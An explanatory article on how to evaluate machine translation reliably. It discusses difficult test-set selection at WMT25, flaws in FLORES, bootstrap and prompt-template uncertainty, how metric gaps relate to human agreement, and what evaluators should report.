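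For WMT25, the organisers looked for harder texts with Sentinel-src-25, a neural network that predicts the human score of a translation from the source text alone. It was trained on human scores from earlier WMT rounds. The organisers ran it on every paragraph, averaged the predictions for each document, kept the documents with the lowest averages and removed garbled ones by hand. For speech, they started with about 2,700 videos per language. They discarded 90% of the clips after sampling and about two thirds of the rest in the manual check.

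One of the English sentences the predictor rated hardest is "City get a nice easy draw at home." A translator has to work out that "City" is a football club and that "draw" means the selection of its opponent, not a tied match. One of the texts rated easiest is the single word "Washington".

The predictor is not very accurate. Given two texts translated by the same system, the 2024 version identified the harder one about 59% of the time, ignoring ties (a Kendall rank correlation of 0.18). The correlation was 0.12 for text length alone and 0.08 for GPT-4o's difficulty ratings. But no method that gives each text a single difficulty score could do much better. Even scoring each text by its true average over all systems and target languages reached only 0.22, because a text that is hard for one system is often easy for another.

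Selecting texts this way also tends to favor long ones. The predictor estimated difficulty less accurately for Gemini 1.5 Pro than for most other systems, so the selected texts could be slightly easier for that model. Proietti and colleagues call this finding preliminary.

The organisers used the predictor only for news, speech and social media because they had too few texts in the other domains. Speech was the hardest domain and fiction the easiest. Kocmi and colleagues think transcription errors made speech hard. This is plausible, since speech was also the hardest domain in Kocmi and colleagues' report on WMT24, before texts were selected with the predictor. Fiction was about as hard as news and social media in 2024, so it may have become the easiest domain in 2025 only because the organisers made the others harder.

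Zouhar, Bafna and colleagues (2026), in *Last Translation Benchmark*, asked contributors to write texts that current models mistranslate. They generally accepted an example only if at least eight of ten models failed it. Each example comes with rules for an LLM judge to check. For the sentence "The two new nurses share the 100m men's world record", a Czech translation fails if it uses "sestra", which implies that the nurses are women. These are the results for five models on a selection of 911 texts, with Google's Gemma 4 as the judge:

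| Model | Passed every rule | chrF | COMET-22 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 43.7% | 58.9 | 76.5 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 34.5% | 55.2 | 74.9 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 15.7% | 50.9 | 70.8 |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 6.7% | 48.8 | 70.2 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 3.4% | 44.9 | 67.0 |

DeepSeek V4 Pro passed more than twice as often as GPT-5.4 Mini, although their COMET scores differ by only 0.6 points. The pass rates don't measure how often a model mistranslates ordinary text, because contributors were looking for failures. Contributors also saw the output of all five models while they wrote, so a model outside those five would have an advantage in this table.

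### Problems with FLORES

FLORES is still the most convenient test for many languages, but its translations are not always good. *The FLORES-101 Evaluation Benchmark for Low-Resource and Multilingual Machine Translation* (2021) reports that the translations in all 101 languages of an earlier version met a 90% quality threshold. In *Languages Still Left Behind*, Taguchi, Mai and colleagues (2025) had native speakers check the first 50 development sentences of FLORES+ in four languages.

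| Language | Correct sentences | Sentences with critical errors |
|---|---|---|
| Japanese | 34 | 4 |
| Asante Twi | 27 | 0 |
| South Azerbaijani | 12 | 1 |
| Jinghpaw | 1 | 13 |

In one English sentence, police ask protesters to move back onto the pavement because traffic is building up. In the version in Jinghpaw, a language of northern Myanmar, the police tell people to organise the houses that blocked the way.

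Only one person checked each language, and 50 sentences is a small sample. Of the 38 faulty Azerbaijani sentences, 29 had spelling errors, many of them involving an invisible character that writers don't all use in the same way. The comparison with the 90% threshold is also imprecise. The 2021 paper doesn't define its quality score in detail, so Taguchi and colleagues tried two formulas, which gave Asante Twi scores of 70% and 94%. Still, these problems can't explain why only one of the 50 Jinghpaw sentences was correct.

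Some source texts also mention things the target language has no settled word for. Jinghpaw has no widely accepted word for a goal in football or a pit stop in motor racing, and no native word for spring, because the region doesn't have four seasons. For such terms, the reference translation contains whatever wording one translator improvised, and a model that produces different wording loses points on BLEU and chrF.

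To see whether this affects comparisons, Taguchi and colleagues fine-tuned NLLB, Meta's translation network for 200 languages, on Jinghpaw stories, dictionary examples and other translated text. These are the BLEU scores of the 600-million-parameter version for English to Jinghpaw:

| Test texts | Original model | Fine-tuned model |
|---|---|---|
| FLORES+ | 9.68 | 3.94 |
| Stories | 3.67 | 11.43 |
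| Dialogues | 13.05 | 21.17 |

The test stories came from the same collection as the training stories, so an improvement on them is unsurprising. The improvement on the dialogues is better evidence because they came from a separate textbook. The model with the higher FLORES score does worse on everyday conversation.

Their criticism that FLORES rewards models for copying names is weaker. They base it on outputs made up of the names from the source and 50 copies of the word "dummy", which averaged 0.29 BLEU. The padding rules out a high score, so this must be 0.29 out of 100. The experiment doesn't show how many points names contribute to the score of a real translation.

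FLORES source texts are translations unless they are in English. Kreutzer, Briakou and colleagues (2025), in *Déjà Vu*, cite research showing that translated source texts make the task easier and have led to false claims that machines match human translators. Such texts may also favour particular models. Kreutzer and colleagues translated chat prompts into another language and back, then had GPT-4o compare answers from Aya Expanse 8B and Gemma 2 9B. Aya's average lead over Gemma grew by 14 percentage points when Aya Expanse 32B translated the prompts, but by only 2 when Google Translate did. They suspect that training had made Aya better adapted to the quirks of translated text.

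### Chance in the choice of texts

Even a good test set is only a sample of the texts that a model might have to translate, and a different sample would give a different gap. Paired bootstrap resampling estimates how different, without any new translations. With 500 segments, it works like this:

1. For each segment, subtract model B's score from model A's.
2. Draw 500 of these differences at random, putting each one back after drawing it, so that some come up several times and others never.
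3. Average the 500 differences.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 several thousand times.
5. Drop the lowest 2.5% and the highest 2.5% of the averages. The range of the rest is a 95% confidence interval for the gap.

If the interval for the score difference includes zero, the test hasn't established which model is better. BLEU pools its counts over all segments, so the program has to recompute both models' BLEU scores for each sample instead of averaging the differences between segment scores.

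Suppose model A scores an average of 0.6 points higher than model B over 500 segments, and the per-segment differences have a standard deviation of 8. The standard error is 8/√500 = 0.36, so the 95% confidence interval is 0.6 ± 1.96 × 0.36, or −0.1 to 1.3. Model A is probably better, but the interval just includes zero, so the difference is not statistically significant at the usual 5% level.

Pairing makes the interval much narrower because subtracting the two models' scores on each segment removes the effect of difficulty they share. If each model's scores have a standard deviation of 15, treating the two sets of scores as independent would give a standard error of √(15²/500 + 15²/500) = 0.95.

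The calculation assumes that the segments are independent, but segments from the same document often aren't. WMT25's 85 segments of English fiction came from two chapters of one story, so a single error about the plot could lower a model's score on many of them. If the 500 segments came from 50 documents of ten segments each, and the differences within a document had a correlation of 0.1, the standard error would rise from 0.36 to 0.49. Resampling whole documents instead of segments accounts for this correlation if there are enough documents.

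### The prompt as a second source of error

The bootstrap keeps the prompt fixed, so its interval leaves out any change that a different wording would make to the gap. Let s be the standard deviation of the segment differences, n the number of segments, τ the standard deviation of the true gap from one template to another, and k the number of templates. If every template uses the same segments and the two kinds of error are independent, then

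standard error = √(s²/n + τ²/k)

With τ = 1.0 and the other numbers as before, the results are:

| Calculation | Standard error | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Ignoring template error | 0.36 | −0.1 to 1.3 |
| One template | 1.06 | −1.5 to 2.7 |
| Five templates | 0.57 | −0.5 to 1.7 |

To establish a lead of 0.6 points, the evaluator would need roughly 2,000 segments and 17 templates. Both numbers have to increase, because the standard error with one template can never fall below 1.0, however many segments are added, and extra templates would still share the same 500 texts.

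A standard deviation of 1.0 is not extreme, given that changing the prompt in the tests on African languages moved the gap between two Gemini models by 7.1 chrF points. In practice, evaluators have to estimate τ from the few templates they tried, which makes the interval even less certain. They can leave out template error if they claim only that one model is better with one particular prompt.

Chance differences between models can easily be mistaken for an effect of the prompt. Kreutzer and colleagues gave three small models a German multiple-choice test with three wordings of the instruction. Llama 3.1 8B came first with one wording, Gemma 2 9B came first with another, and the two models tied when the third was used. The published percentages are consistent with a test of 139 questions, where one answer is worth 0.7 percentage points. With the wording that put Gemma first, the top and bottom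 models were only two answers apart.

### How many texts and how many comparisons

According to research that Kreutzer and colleagues cite, about 1,500 source texts are usually enough to rank even close translation systems. The number depends on the language and the size of the gap between the systems. When Kreutzer and colleagues compared Aya Expanse 8B with Alibaba's Qwen2.5 7B on chat prompts, a few Hebrew prompts were enough to establish a difference, but 300 Chinese prompts were not.

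When two models are compared on many language pairs, some differences will look significant by chance. If two equally good models were compared in all 1,056 FLORES directions that Tencent tested, on average about 53 comparisons would show a significant difference at the usual 5% level. The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the 5% by the number of comparisons, so with 30 language pairs each difference has to be significant at about 0.17%. This makes false positives rare but also misses more real differences.

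### When people agree with the metric

A difference can be statistically solid and still too small to matter. Kocmi, Zouhar and colleagues (2024), in *Navigating the Metrics Maze*, measured how often human judges prefer the system with the higher metric score. They used human judgments of 6,530 pairs of systems from Microsoft's own data, grouped the pairs by the size of the metric difference, and fitted a curve. The table shows the difference needed for a given rate of agreement, with all metrics on a scale of 0 to 100:

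| Metric | 60% agreement | 80% agreement | 90% agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| BLEU | 0.78 | 2.34 | never reached |
| chrF | 0.54 | 1.63 | 3.05 |
| COMET-22 | 0.18 | 0.56 | 0.94 |
| CometKiwi-22 | 0.16 | 0.53 | 0.85 |
| XCOMET-XXL | 0.37 | 1.24 | 1.99 |

Human judges would therefore agree with a 0.6-point lead slightly more than 80% of the time on COMET-22, but only a little over 60% of the time on chrF. With 5,000 segments instead of 500, and ignoring template error, the interval would shrink to between 0.4 and 0.8, making the lead statistically significant. On chrF, however, human judges would still disagree with it nearly 40% of the time. These percentages describe average human scores for whole systems, so even 90% agreement doesn't mean that someone reading a single translation would notice the difference.

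The thresholds also depend on whether the systems are related. A 2-point BLEU lead matched human judgment about 90% of the time when a new version was compared with its predecessor, but only about 55% of the time when the systems were unrelated. Kocmi and colleagues conclude that nobody should use BLEU or chrF to compare unrelated systems.

That advice may be too strict for today's models. Almost none of the systems in the 2024 study were language models, and at WMT26 chrF agreed with human system rankings better than COMET-22 did. A model optimised for COMET can also lead by a full point on that metric without people seeing a difference in quality. Hard texts tend to widen the gaps between models, so a threshold from ordinary texts may be too low for a test like WMT25. The table is best treated as a rough guide to which differences are too small to interpret.

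### What an average over languages hides

In the comparison of Aya Expanse 8B and Qwen2.5 7B, Aya's win rate was 49 percentage points higher on average over 23 languages. It led by 93 points in Hebrew but trailed by 21 in English. Someone choosing a chatbot for English from the average alone would choose the wrong model.

Averaging translation scores across languages can hide a model's lead on one of them. Tower+ 9B leads Gemma 3 12B on Czech in WMT25's automatic scores, but averaging its Czech and Egyptian Arabic scores would put it well behind.

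Averages are even less reliable when the models didn't translate the same languages. Suppose model A scores 90 for French and 60 for Maasai, while model B scores 85 for French and skips Maasai. Model B has the higher average, 85 to 75, although model A scored higher on French, the only language both translated. Zouhar and colleagues leave out examples in languages that a model doesn't support, so some of their pass rates cover different sets of texts.

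*FACET at WMT 2026 Automated Translation Quality Evaluation Task* ranks systems separately for each language pair, because its judge finds more errors in some languages than in others. Kreutzer and colleagues recommend publishing each language's score beside any average and accounting for which languages each model supports.

### What to report

Readers can interpret or repeat a zero-shot comparison only if they know how the evaluator ran it. At a minimum, the evaluator should state the following:

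| Item | What to state |
|---|---|
| Prompt | The full wording, including any system message and line breaks, and how many other templates the evaluator tried |
| Chat template | Which one the evaluator used, or that the online service added its own |
| Model | The exact version and the date of the run, since a company can change the model behind a name |
| Reasoning | On or off, with any limit on its length |
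| Decoding | The temperature, the number of attempts and how the evaluator chose among them |
| Extraction | The rule, the share of replies that failed, and how failures counted |
| Metric | The version and settings, or the model and prompt of an LLM judge |
| Scores | A figure and an interval for each language pair, with the number of segments |
| Human check | Who read the output, how much of it, and in which languages |

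Published results often omit details needed to compare models. Kreutzer and colleagues surveyed the reports that accompany new open multilingual models and found that FLORES-200 is one of the most popular tests. But some developers score it with chrF, others with COMET-22 or a variant of BLEU, so the results aren't comparable. Some reports don't state which languages the developers tested, and few cover all the languages the model supports. In language-model evaluation generally, developers rarely disclose every detail of system prompts, formatting, temperature and answer extraction.

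Sayeedi and colleagues publish their code and prompt, but their general test sets include WMT texts from 2018 and 2019, which have been public long enough to be in the models' training data. They also discuss how little a DeepSeek-based model with 70 billion parameters gained over one with 32 billion. The gains were 1.25 BLEU on legal texts and 0.66 on medical ones. They give no confidence interval for either figure, and with gains this small, it is hard to tell whether the larger model was better at all.

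Software can automate much of this reporting. Researchers used to calculate BLEU in slightly different ways, so their scores didn't match. SacreBLEU, a program released in 2018, solved this by printing each score with a short signature that records the settings. An evaluation script could record the prompt, model version, temperature and extraction rule in the same way.

Publishing the outputs helps even more, because other researchers can apply a new metric or a different extraction rule without running the models again. The WMT25 organisers released every submission with the source texts, references and human judgments, and the script they used to collect translations from language models. Once a company withdraws a commercial model, rerunning it may be impossible, but anyone can still rescore its saved translations.

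A small human check can catch serious failures. If a speaker of the target language reads 100 randomly chosen outputs and finds none in the wrong language, the true rate of such outputs is probably below 3%. Deciding which of two good models translates better takes far more reading, by annotators who don't know which model produced each translation.
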